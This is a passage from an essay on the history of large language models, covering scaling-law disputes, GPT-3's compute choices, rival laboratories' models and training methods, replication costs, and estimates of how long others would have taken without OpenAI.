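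Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a compatible answer with a different method. They assumed DeepMind's formula was correct, simulated models of the sizes OpenAI had used, and excluded embedding parameters from the count, which gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

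The two 2024 papers disagree about how much each error contributed, but they agree that OpenAI's exponent came from miscounting in small models and that the learning rate was not the main cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives the older explanation, which attributes the discrepancy to OpenAI's use of losses from early in training.

DeepMind's own fit also needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) describes an attempt to replicate it from partly reconstructed data. According to Pearce and Song, a refit by Epoch AI raised the third method's exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, in line with the other two methods.

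OpenAI's law for the loss has also changed. DeepMind's formula includes a floor for the unpredictability of text itself:

loss = floor + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

In Epoch AI's refit, the floor on loss is 1.82, and using ten times the computation closes about a third of the remaining gap. For a model trained with as much computation as GPT-3, that lowers the total loss by about 3%, while OpenAI's law, which has no floor, predicts 11%. The two groups used different text, so the comparison is loose, but the newer law suggests considerably smaller gains from further computation.

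Few developers of the largest models now use either set of exponents without checking it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta measured its own scaling curves for Llama 3, using its own text and models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Meta did this partly because laws that come from small training runs can be "noisy and unreliable".

### Did GPT-3 need the laws to be exactly right?

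DeepMind's formula can be used to estimate how much performance OpenAI lost by following the wrong advice. The table shows three ways of dividing GPT-3's computation and the loss that Epoch AI's refit of the formula predicts for each.

| Split of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2020 formula, taken literally | 310 billion | 170 billion | 2.03 |
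| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.01 |
| Best split by the refit | 53 billion | 990 billion | 1.99 |

OpenAI did not follow its own formula exactly, which would have made GPT-3 nearly twice as large and trained it on about half the text. Its actual choice raised the loss by less than 1%, or by nearly 2% according to DeepMind's original fit. A better split between model size and training text could have reached the same loss with 40% to 60% of the computation OpenAI used. These figures are rough because both fits are based on much smaller models and on DeepMind's text.

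A small difference in loss can matter. By the same refit, Chinchilla's loss was only 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla was clearly the better model. A GPT-3 with 53 billion parameters would probably have done somewhat better on the tests and needed less than a third of the memory. It would also have needed twice the roughly 500 billion tokens in all of GPT-3's sources, so OpenAI would have had to repeat pages or accept worse ones.

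GPT-3 depended on the loss continuing to fall smoothly at sizes far beyond the models that OpenAI had measured, and on a lower loss bringing useful abilities. It did not depend on the exponent of 0.73, which described how to split the computing budget between model size and training data. If the loss had stopped falling at 10 billion parameters, no split would have made the project succeed.

An error in OpenAI's 2020 paper wasted about $4 million to $6 million of computing in GPT-3's training run, at Amazon's list price. Laboratories that later built larger models on the same 300 billion tokens wasted more. According to the web essay *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), an article that spread on Chinese social media in July 2026 called GPT-3 a "bloated" product of the error and claimed a far larger waste, a trillion dollars of computing across the industry.

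## Large language models built by other laboratories

Before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, three other companies had each trained a language model several times the size of GPT-2. In the little more than two years after the announcement, about ten more groups trained models with roughly as much computation as GPT-3. The earlier models are better evidence of what laboratories would have done without GPT-3's example, because their makers had not seen its results. The later models are mostly evidence of how hard the work was for people who already knew it would succeed.

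| Model | Laboratory | Published | Parameters | Chips | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA, US | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 512 V100 GPUs | Show that larger models could beat existing records |
| T5 | Google, US | October 2019 | 11 billion | Parts of 1,024-chip TPU pods | Compare training methods, then test their limits with scale |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft, US | February 2020 | 17 billion | 256 V100 GPUs | Follow the trend that larger models do better; improve products |
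| *GPT-3* | *OpenAI, US* | *May 2020* | *175 billion* | *V100 GPUs* | *Test whether GPT-2's abilities grow with scale* |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | April 2021 | 200 billion | 2,048 Huawei Ascend chips | Build a model like GPT-3 for Chinese |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion | NVIDIA A100 GPUs | Apply GPT-3's approach to Korean |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion | NVIDIA GPUs | Offer developers a model as a paid service |
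| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA, US | October 2021 | 530 billion | NVIDIA A100 GPUs | Push size further with the two companies' software |
| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | December 2021 | 280 billion | Google TPUs | Study the effects of scale; support safety research |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, volunteers in several countries | February 2022 | 20 billion | 96 A100 GPUs | Give the public a model like GPT-3 |
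| PaLM | Google, US | April 2022 | 540 billion | 6,144 TPUs | Test how far scaling goes on Google's new training system |
| OPT-175B | Meta, US | May 2022 | 175 billion | 992 A100 GPUs | Replicate GPT-3 and share it with researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience, international, with French state funding | July 2022 | 176 billion | 384 A100 GPUs | Build an open model in many languages |

### Three models before GPT-3

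NVIDIA, which sells the processors that large language models need, built the model that drew most heavily on GPT-2. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) copied GPT-2's design and the way OpenAI had tested it. They trained on 174 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, news articles, stories in Common Crawl, and OpenWebText, a substitute for GPT-2's training data made by students at Brown University. They wrote that larger language models were "dramatically more useful" for tasks such as answering questions, and wanted to show that still larger ones would set new records.

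NVIDIA's largest model had 8.3 billion parameters and trained on 157 billion tokens. Based on NVIDIA's timings, training took about nine days on 512 V100s, which would have cost around $350,000 at Amazon's 2017 list price. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, models of 0.36, 2.5 and 8.3 billion parameters scored 45.2%, 61.7% and 66.5%. GPT-2 had scored 63.2% with 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI had filtered out unlikely answers and NVIDIA had not, so NVIDIA's real lead was larger than the scores show.

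Shoeybi and colleagues also scaled up BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in missing words. Earlier researchers had found that BERT got worse beyond about 336 million parameters, which could reasonably have been taken as a sign that scaling had stopped working. The NVIDIA group found that the cause of the decline was the order of two operations in each layer. After they changed the order, models with 0.34, 1.3 and 3.9 billion parameters scored 83.0%, 87.3% and 89.5% on a reading test.

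Google's T5 appeared a month after NVIDIA's paper and depended less on GPT-2. Colin Raffel, Noam Shazeer and their colleagues wanted to compare the many ways of training a model on plain text and then adapting it to specific tasks with labelled examples. Their model learned mainly by restoring short runs of tokens removed from web pages.

Google's *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* justified scale with the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise. The paper cited eight works, including GPT-2, Baidu's scaling study and Google's language models of 2016 and 2017, as evidence that neural networks improve with size and data.

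They then asked how best to use four times as much computation. The table gives the scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that most college-educated people can solve.

| Use of the computation | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, 220 million parameters | 71.4 |
| Four copies, trained separately, with averaged predictions | 71.7 |
| Same size, four times the training | 74.7 |
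| Twice the size, twice the training | 77.2 |
| Four times the size, same training | 78.0 |

Averaging several models gave the best results on summarisation and on some of the translation tests, but a larger model usually beat a small one with more training. The last two rows were nearly equal across the tests, so the experiment could not settle how to divide computation between model size and training, a question on which OpenAI and DeepMind later disagreed.

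Google's largest T5 model had 11 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. It scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, where the previous record was 84.6 and people scored 89.8, but it set no records in translation. The group enlarged mainly the feed-forward matrices because TPUs multiply large dense matrices most efficiently. Raffel and colleagues believed in scale, but they called large models inconvenient and recommended research on cheaper ones.

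Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 10 February 2020 and described it as the largest published language model, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). Microsoft wrote in *Turing-NLG* that it was "following the trend that larger natural language models lead to better results". It trained the model on the same kind of text as NVIDIA, with the same training settings, so GPT-2 influenced Turing-NLG partly through NVIDIA's work.

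Microsoft also had a business reason to build Turing-NLG. It expected one large model shared among many tasks to be more efficient than a new model for each, and adapting a large model took fewer expensive labelled examples. After a few thousand training examples, Turing-NLG answered questions better than an older system that had trained several times on the full set of up to 100,000. The team worked on products including Bing and Office. At first, only a small group of academics could try the model.

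Turing-NLG scored 68.0% on LAMBADA, 1.5 points above an NVIDIA model half its size. Sceptics of scaling cited this small gain shortly before GPT-3 appeared.

These three models used much less training computation than GPT-3. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, NVIDIA's took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP and Microsoft's about 1.6 × 10²². T5, for which the factor is three, took about 3 × 10²². GPT-3 used ten times as much as T5 and forty times as much as NVIDIA's model. Other companies had started scaling up language models before GPT-3, but none of these three companies scaled as far or reported giving its model solved examples in the prompt.

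### Splitting one model across many processors

All three companies had to overcome the limited memory of their chips. According to Microsoft, a single GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory could train a model of at most about 1.3 billion parameters. The Adam training method needs roughly 16 bytes for each parameter, or about 21 gigabytes for a model of that size, and intermediate results take up much of the rest. Giving each GPU different passages of text speeds up training but does not solve the memory problem, because every GPU still needs a complete copy of the model.

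Engineers can divide the model by layers, so that one GPU holds the first few layers and passes its results to the next GPU. Google published a system of this kind, GPipe, in 2018. Its weakness is that the last GPUs wait for the first results to reach them, and the first GPUs wait while the last results finish.

Engineers can also divide each layer among several GPUs, which then work on the same matrix at once. Google's Mesh-TensorFlow, which the T5 group used, already allowed this in 2018, but programmers had to rewrite their models for it. Shoeybi and colleagues did it for transformers with a few additions to ordinary code in PyTorch, a free programming framework.

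The feed-forward step of their largest model uses one matrix to turn 3,072 inputs into 12,288 intermediate results, and a second matrix to turn those into 3,072 outputs.

1. Both GPUs receive all 3,072 inputs. Each holds half of the first matrix and calculates 6,144 of the intermediate results.
2. Each GPU applies the non-linear function to its own results.
3. Each output of the second matrix is a sum over all 12,288 intermediate results. Each GPU adds up the part of the sum that comes from its own 6,144.
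4. The GPUs exchange their partial sums and add them together.

The GPUs exchange data only once, at the end. Splitting the sums in the first matrix instead would require another exchange before the second step, because applying the non-linear function to each partial sum and then adding the results can give a different answer from applying it to the total. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two partial sums are 3 and −2. The correct result is 1, but applying the function to each part first gives 3 + 0 = 3.

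The attention step is easier to divide because a transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, and each GPU can take some of them. NVIDIA's largest model had 24 heads spread across eight GPUs. Each layer needed two exchanges of data between GPUs when the model made a prediction and two more when the program worked out the adjustments.

Sending the final layer's scores for the whole vocabulary between GPUs would have taken too long, so the group calculated most of the loss on each GPU and exchanged only a few numbers per token.

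These exchanges were fast because each copy's eight GPUs sat in the same server. NVIDIA ran 64 copies and gave each one different passages. Together, the 512 GPUs performed 15.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, 76% of the rate they would have reached without communication.

With NVIDIA's method alone, Microsoft would have had to split each copy of its model across 16 GPUs and use 1,024 GPUs in total. Adding its own library, DeepSpeed, which includes a memory-saving method called ZeRO, reduced this to four GPUs per copy and 256 in total.

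Ordinarily, every copy of the model stores its own identical set of the running averages that Adam uses. ZeRO removes this duplication by having each GPU store and update only a small share of them, after which the GPUs send one another the updated parameters. In a rough calculation for a model with 17 billion parameters, with each copy split across four GPUs, the parameters and their proposed adjustments take 4 bytes per parameter when stored as 16-bit numbers, or 17 gigabytes per GPU. Adam's averages and a more precise copy of the parameters take another 12 bytes per parameter, or 51 gigabytes per GPU, far more than a V100 has. ZeRO spreads this second group across all 256 GPUs, so it takes less than one gigabyte on each.

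Both companies released this software for free. NVIDIA published its code with the paper, and Microsoft released DeepSpeed on the day it announced Turing-NLG, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft trains world's largest Transformer language model*. OpenAI kept its GPT-3 training software private, but in April 2021 NVIDIA researchers explained how to combine the different ways of splitting the work across thousands of GPUs, which provided a public solution to the main engineering obstacle to training a model of GPT-3's size.

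### The models after GPT-3

DeepMind was probably the first to train a better model than GPT-3. It trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but published nothing about it for another year. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher who joined from OpenAI in October 2019, said that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, with safety research in mind, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

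Companies in Asia wanted models in their own languages. Naver installed a new supercomputer in October 2020 and announced HyperCLOVA the following May, a year after GPT-3. Huawei's PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but trained on only about 40 billion tokens, or 0.2 per parameter, compared with GPT-3's 1.7. Its training took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's, and the model was almost certainly weaker. In December 2021, four years after its scaling study, Baidu published a Chinese model with 260 billion parameters, using computing from a laboratory sponsored by the Chinese government.

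AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, was the smallest company to build such a model. It had raised $34.5 million in total and probably spent several million of that on training Jurassic-1 Jumbo. NVIDIA and Microsoft, both much larger companies, combined their earlier projects into a model with 530 billion parameters. Google finished PaLM around November 2021, some 18 months after GPT-3, although it had more computing power than almost anyone else.

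EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, set out to replicate GPT-3 in full. Google's programme of free TPUs did not provide enough computation, so the group made an agreement with CoreWeave, which was building a GPU rental business. EleutherAI's members paid nothing for the computing; CoreWeave wanted people to test its hardware and find out what customers training large models would need. Because CoreWeave's budget was limited and GPUs were scarce, EleutherAI ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters.

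BLOOM also depended on a sponsor. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started the project, and hundreds of researchers contributed. French research agencies provided computing time worth about €3 million on a public supercomputer.

### What it took to replicate GPT-3

Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied nine of these models in detail, including GPT-3. His *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) reports that 23 months passed between GPT-3's publication and its first successful explicit replication, Meta's OPT-175B.

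Those 23 months are a poor guide to how long the work takes. Meta took only 78 days from the start of the project to the finished model, including 33 days of training. Cottier knew of only one other group, EleutherAI, that had explicitly tried to replicate GPT-3. Most laboratories with enough resources preferred to build a larger model or one in another language, which would attract more attention than a copy.

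DeepMind took seven months to train a better model, which is a fairer measure of how fast a strong competitor could follow, but the figure depends on the starting date. Cottier thought, without much confidence, that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 by October 2019, which would put DeepMind about 14 months behind in training. Rethink Priorities also estimated that OpenAI could have published its paper four months earlier and DeepMind its own nine months earlier, and that both companies waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

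The table gives Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and its replica, with ranges that he thought 90% likely to contain the true figure.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, with trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

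The $12 million estimate is close to the $11 million that GPT-3's GPU-hours would have cost at Amazon's list price. The estimates for all computing are much less reliable, because they assume that a project uses two to five times as much computing as its final training run. EleutherAI, which had already trained several smaller models, used only about one and a half times as much.

Most of the fall in the price of training came from better chips, and the rest came from a lower price per GPU-hour. Meta used 992 A100s, the successor to the V100, for 33 days, or about 790,000 GPU-hours, compared with 3.5 million for GPT-3. Meta also had OpenAI's paper and NVIDIA's public code.

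Experience could partly make up for a smaller budget. Cottier estimated that only three to seven leading laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with $2 million for computing in total, because so small a budget left almost no room for mistakes. With $10 million, four people with a combined two years of full-time experience might have managed it. He acknowledged that his model was simple and gave it a 70% chance of being roughly right.

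For most organisations, the main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people who could train such models. Rethink Priorities estimated that the average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a range from 3 to 81 times. Collecting GPT-3's text would have cost about $660,000, a small part of the total cost. Salaries understate how scarce skilled engineers were, though, because a laboratory that could afford them might still have been unable to hire them.

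Cottier's view of Google and DeepMind was close to Gwern's. He thought they already had the means to build models like GPT-3 but did not yet understand how useful such models could be or how predictably they improve with scale. He based this partly on interviews with a handful of researchers and on the dates of published models, so it is only a plausible reading. It fits T5 well, since its developers knew that larger models did better and still stopped at 11 billion parameters.

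Cottier judges that publicity helped other laboratories more than any other factor, including sponsored computing and free software. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without its usual blog post, and few people searched for the model at first. Interest rose sharply seven or eight weeks later, when early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing computer code. The information had been available since May, so laboratories may have needed to see an impressive demonstration before they would spend millions of dollars.

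Almost every project that Cottier studied outside Google and China used free software. AI21 Labs, EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all used NVIDIA's code, and all but Meta also appear to have used DeepSpeed. EleutherAI's main developer found both tools frustrating but was glad to have them. Even so, Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that by late 2022 no university, government laboratory or independent group had built a publicly known model like GPT-3 without help from a well-funded AI company.

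### How widely the capability had spread by 2026

Running a large model is much cheaper than training one. Rethink Priorities calculated that anyone with a copy of BLOOM could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 of rented computing, while buying the same amount from OpenAI would have cost about $4,000. When Meta and BigScience released the parameters of their models in 2022, the number of people who could run a model like GPT-3 themselves rose from the staff of a few companies to hundreds or thousands.

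Later open models, whose parameters anyone can download, passed GPT-3 long ago. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models, whose parameters companies keep private, by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it found an average gap of about three months, using an index that combines many tests.

Using the same index, Epoch AI reported in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This average does not measure the same thing as the three-month gap for open models. Several of the best open models were Chinese by early 2026, but Meta, an American company, made the leading ones for much of the period.

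The three-month figure probably makes open models look closer to closed models than they are. Test scores are easier to match than general usefulness, because a developer can train specifically for the tests. The comparison also starts when a closed model becomes public, and companies may use their models internally for months before that. DeepMind, for example, had Gopher for a year before publishing anything about it.

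People who download an open model can use it without the cluster that trained it, but they don't gain the ability to build the next one, so they depend on a few well-funded companies to keep releasing new models.

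## Whether another laboratory would have done it

About ten groups trained models on roughly the scale of GPT-3 within just over two years of OpenAI's announcement, so other laboratories were clearly able to follow. It is harder to say whether one of them would have gone first if OpenAI had not. People have argued about this since the summer of 2020, and their estimates of how much later such a model would have appeared range from about six months to more than ten years.

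People who argue about whether another laboratory would have done it are not always considering the same scenario. Some imagine that OpenAI had never existed, others that it had kept GPT-3 secret, and others that people who feared advanced AI had never gone to work in the field.

### What each group had

Several groups came close to a landmark result. The table shows what each had at the time and what it did, with OpenAI for comparison.

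| Group | Result within reach | Hardware | Data | Evidence that scale would pay | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugano, early 2012 | AlexNet | Four graphics cards | ImageNet, free to entrants | Its deep networks had won contests | Did not enter |
| Google, 2017 | GPT-2 | More than enough | 130 billion words of news | Larger language models did better | Chose models that needed little computation |
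| Baidu, 2017 | GPT-2 | GPUs and people who could program them | Web text, free to collect | Its own learning curves | Worked on its existing products |
| NVIDIA, 2019 | GPT-3 | Made the chips | 174 gigabytes of text | Its own models improved with size | Stopped at 8.3 billion parameters |
| Google, 2019 | GPT-3 | Enough for Meena, with a third of GPT-3's computation | C4, about 125 billion words | T5 experiments, Baidu's curves, GPT-2 | Stopped at 11 billion parameters |
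| Microsoft, early 2020 | GPT-3 | Was building a 10,000-GPU machine for OpenAI | Much the same text as NVIDIA | NVIDIA's results and its own | Stopped at 17 billion parameters, and funded OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 2020 | GPT-3 | V100s from Microsoft | About 500 billion tokens | GPT-2 and the scaling laws | Trained 175 billion parameters |

From 2017 on, the companies differed little in hardware and data, but they had different evidence about scaling. NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft had each seen a few models improve with size. OpenAI had measured how models improved with scale over a hundred-millionfold range of computation and could forecast the loss of the model it wanted to build.

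That affects how to read the last column. If two companies have the same evidence and only one spends the money, its managers are probably bolder. But if the company that spends also has better evidence, its managers may just have faced an easier decision. Still, OpenAI had set out to collect that evidence, and Google could have done the same at any time after 2017.

Microsoft stopped at 17 billion parameters with its own model, but it supplied the GPUs on which OpenAI trained a model ten times that size. A rich company could therefore support such training without sharing OpenAI's confidence in scaling, as long as it thought OpenAI was worth investing in.

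### The argument that the means were enough

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, some people argued that OpenAI had done little more than arrive early. Other companies' language models were also growing, and hardware was getting cheaper. NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test its training software, DeepSpeed. Neither company needed a theory of intelligence, because larger models gave better results and a company could try the next size up for a few million dollars a run. OpenAI's belief in scale let it jump straight to 175 billion parameters, but on this view the others would have reached that size in smaller steps, at most a few years later.

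NVIDIA and Microsoft were indeed training larger models, but each increase in size costs more than the last. At Amazon's list price, NVIDIA's training run would have cost about $350,000 and GPT-3's about $11 million. A research manager can often approve the smaller sum, but spending the larger one on a model with no product attached probably needs approval from a senior executive, who will ask what the money buys. Before GPT-3, nobody had a good answer to that question.

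An older version of the argument relies on hardware forecasts. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate how fast a computer must be to match the brain. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to reach the necessary power in the 2020s.

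Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. At the speed OpenAI measured while training GPT-3, four V100s do about 10¹⁴ floating-point operations a second, and from 2017 anyone could rent four of them for about $12 an hour. The comparison is rough because Moravec counted instructions, not floating-point operations. He also expected supercomputers to reach that speed first, but thought their owners would keep them for physical simulations, and wrote that "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable."

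AlexNet supports his view. According to Moravec, the fastest machines of 1998 did a few trillion instructions a second. At 3 trillion, one of them could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in about two days. At a third of full speed, it would have taken five or six days, the same as two gaming cards took in 2012. But nobody in 1998 had the labelled photographs needed to train AlexNet. GPT-3's arithmetic would have taken the same machine more than 3,000 years.

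GPT-3 does not fit this pattern, because OpenAI did not wait for computing power to become cheap. It used thousands of expensive chips at once, on the kind of machine that Moravec expected scientists to reserve for simulations. Cheap hardware can explain why neural networks came back around 2012, but not why one laboratory spent millions of dollars on a language model when others could have. Hardware forecasts alone are also a poor guide to when results will arrive. According to the wiki page *Hans Moravec*, he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. It did not, although he got the growth in processing power almost exactly right.

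In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both worked out. They thought an invention becomes almost inevitable once a society has all the parts for it. Robert Merton, another sociologist, later argued that such "multiples" are the normal case. He suggested that when a discovery seems to have only one maker, it is often because rivals dropped their own work on hearing the news.

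Some of the steps towards large language models fit this theory well. Four groups ran neural networks on graphics cards within about six years. Bell Laboratories and Baidu each found power laws in learning curves, 24 years apart, and Rosenfeld and colleagues came close to OpenAI's scaling laws at about the same time. A few people could try each of these with the equipment available to them. GPT-3 fits less well, since nobody else trained anything like it before May 2020. Merton could have replied that no one could discover the result independently once OpenAI had published it, but that reply also makes his theory hard to refute.

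Another weakness of lists of multiples is that they record only the ideas people took up, so they leave out any idea that went unused for decades although all its parts existed. People who think belief in scale was the scarce ingredient say neural networks were such an idea.

### Shared staff

Merton's theory assumes that discoverers work independently, and most of the people who scaled language models did not. Sutskever helped build AlexNet in Toronto and worked at Google before he co-founded OpenAI. Amodei went from Baidu to Google to OpenAI, and by 2019 several people from Baidu's projects were building large models at Google and NVIDIA. Irving, who said that DeepMind was scaling up language models before GPT-3, had just arrived from OpenAI. Google, NVIDIA and DeepMind all turned to larger models within a year or so, perhaps because researchers who moved between laboratories took the idea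 with them.

This weakens the claim that several laboratories would each have found scaling on their own. But it also means that AI's history would have changed much less without OpenAI as a company than without Sutskever and Amodei. Had the company not existed, they would presumably have gone on working on neural networks, quite possibly at Google, which had more chips, though Google might not have given them millions of dollars' worth of computing for one model.

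### The argument that few people believed in scale

Gwern's explanation in *The Scaling Hypothesis* is that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction, which Sutskever called "the missing piece". In Gwern's account, Google Brain wanted models it could soon put to use, for example in translation, while DeepMind believed it would have to invent the right method for each function of the brain and then assemble the parts. DeepMind would spend heavily to scale up a method that already worked, as it did with its game-playing programs, but it would not bet the company on scale alone.

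OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind. Gwern points out that it could never have won by DeepMind's method, so it had little to lose by trying another. The difference between them was therefore partly one of incentives, since a small laboratory has more reason than a well-funded one to try an approach that is unlikely to work.

Researchers without much computing power also found it hard to believe in neural networks. Gwern quotes the AI researcher Peter Norvig, who was a graduate student at Berkeley around 1981 when Geoffrey Hinton came to talk about them. Norvig and his friends built a neural network, and it learned some toy problems. On the first real problem it ran for about two days without settling on an answer, so they gave up and went back to other methods. By Gwern's estimate, the whole run would have taken less than a thousandth of a second on a 2020 GPU.

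The best support for Gwern's view comes from inside OpenAI. The blog essay *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of how OpenAI chose GPT-3's size. Microsoft was about to deliver a machine with 10,000 V100s, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and others wanted smaller steps, which they thought more scientific. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him. If Hao's account is right, the decision depended on a few people even at the laboratory most committed to scale.

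It was reasonable for Google's executives to hesitate, though, since even Gwern, who was very sympathetic to scaling, had doubts. He admits that he had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, and that the results from Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had made him think returns were already shrinking. He knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 would be able to do.

Gwern also predicted in 2020 that few organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". On 26 October he noted that 152 days had passed since GPT-3 and nobody had announced a dense model larger than Turing-NLG, let alone GPT-3. He thought rivals were "too hidebound and deeply philosophically wrong to ever admit fault" until it was too late.

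DeepMind started training Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, the following month. Gwern could not have known this because DeepMind kept the model secret for a year. By July 2022 even a start-up had followed. In October 2025 Gwern added a note to the text answering "Roughly, yes" to his own question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

So he was wrong about how firmly rivals held their doubts, since DeepMind acted within months. This does not refute his claim about the period before GPT-3, because belief can be rare before a demonstration and common soon after.

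### Estimates of the delay

Many people take a position between these two, thinking that the leaders changed when large language models arrived but not the outcome. They argue that a group starting ten years late would have cheaper chips, so it would catch up quickly and finish perhaps a few years behind.

The table lists estimates of the delay. Several come from arguments among people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The first two are Cottier's, with ranges he thought 90% likely to contain the true delay.

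| What the estimate removes | What would have come later | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that GPT-3 existed | Large language models at DeepMind and Google | 6 months (1 to 18) |
| OpenAI's lead over the general trend | A model with GPT-3's training computation | 11 months (5 to 17) |
| OpenAI's work on scaling | Models as large as GPT-3 | A handful of years at most |
| OpenAI's choice to scale up GPT-2 and train models on human feedback | A chatbot like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years |
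| Two early writers on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom | The state of AI in 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| The whole community that worries about AGI | AGI | 6 to 48 months, about 5 years, or more than 10 years |

Cottier reached his 11 months by combining three methods. The first used the average trend in training computation, which would have reached GPT-3's level in June 2022. The second allowed for large projects often using ten times the computation of the average trend, and gave July 2020. The third relied on a researcher who had trained large models and thought that GPT-3 had sped up other laboratories by about a year, which suggested May 2021. Cottier gave the second method half of the weight and got April 2021. The three dates span almost two years, so the average depends heavily on the weights he chose.

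Few people argue that the delay would have been longer than ten years. Those who do have to explain why no company or hobbyist would have tried for a decade, while chips got cheaper and larger models visibly did better. One participant in these arguments, who thought the speed-up was around five years, put the chance of more than ten at about 3%.

### Extending the trend of 2019

A simpler estimate uses the growth of the largest dense language models. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG a year later with 17 billion, so the size doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, another 3.4 doublings, about a year after Turing-NLG. If the estimate starts with NVIDIA's model of September 2019 instead of GPT-2, each doubling takes about four and a half months,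 and growing from Turing-NLG's size to GPT-3's takes almost a year and a half.

Those dates are only eight to twelve months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but the method is weak because the trend meant to show what others would have done without OpenAI starts with OpenAI's own GPT-2. Leaving GPT-2 out of the calculation does not remove its influence, since NVIDIA copied its design and Microsoft used NVIDIA's settings.

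Google trained large language models before OpenAI did, so its record is a somewhat cleaner test. Its recurrent network of early 2016 had 1.04 billion parameters, and T5 had 11 billion in October 2019. Most of the 2016 model's parameters were in its little-used last layer, so the table shows the result with and without them.

| Series | What it measures | When it reaches GPT-3's level |
|---|---|---|
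| GPT-2 to Turing-NLG | Parameters | Early 2021 |
| NVIDIA's model to Turing-NLG | Parameters | May 2021 |
| NVIDIA's model to Turing-NLG | Training computation | Autumn 2021 |
| Google's 2016 model to T5, without the last layer of the 2016 model | Parameters | Mid-2022 |
| Google's 2016 model to T5 | Parameters | Early 2024 |

Google's record suggests a delay of two to almost four years. OpenAI influenced that record too, since the T5 group cited GPT-2 among its reasons for scaling up. Measuring by training computation gives different estimates, because Google had already used at least a quarter as much for Meena as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

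None of these series has more than four points, so a straight-line fit is weak evidence of a trend. Published models also fell behind the trend after GPT-3. Even at the slower pace, somebody other than OpenAI would have published a dense model of about 60 billion parameters by late October 2020, but nobody had. Within weeks, DeepMind privately exceeded the trend.

### Why the models after GPT-3 cannot settle it

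The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and that governments had given this away by using the bomb. In a passage Gwern quotes, Wiener says that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some 50% of his way toward that answer". Other countries would then need only a few years to build their own bomb.

Every laboratory that followed GPT-3 knew that the approach worked. The seven months that Rethink Priorities counted for DeepMind and the 18 that Google took to finish PaLM therefore measure how long the work takes people who know it will succeed, not how long they would have waited to try it without GPT-3.

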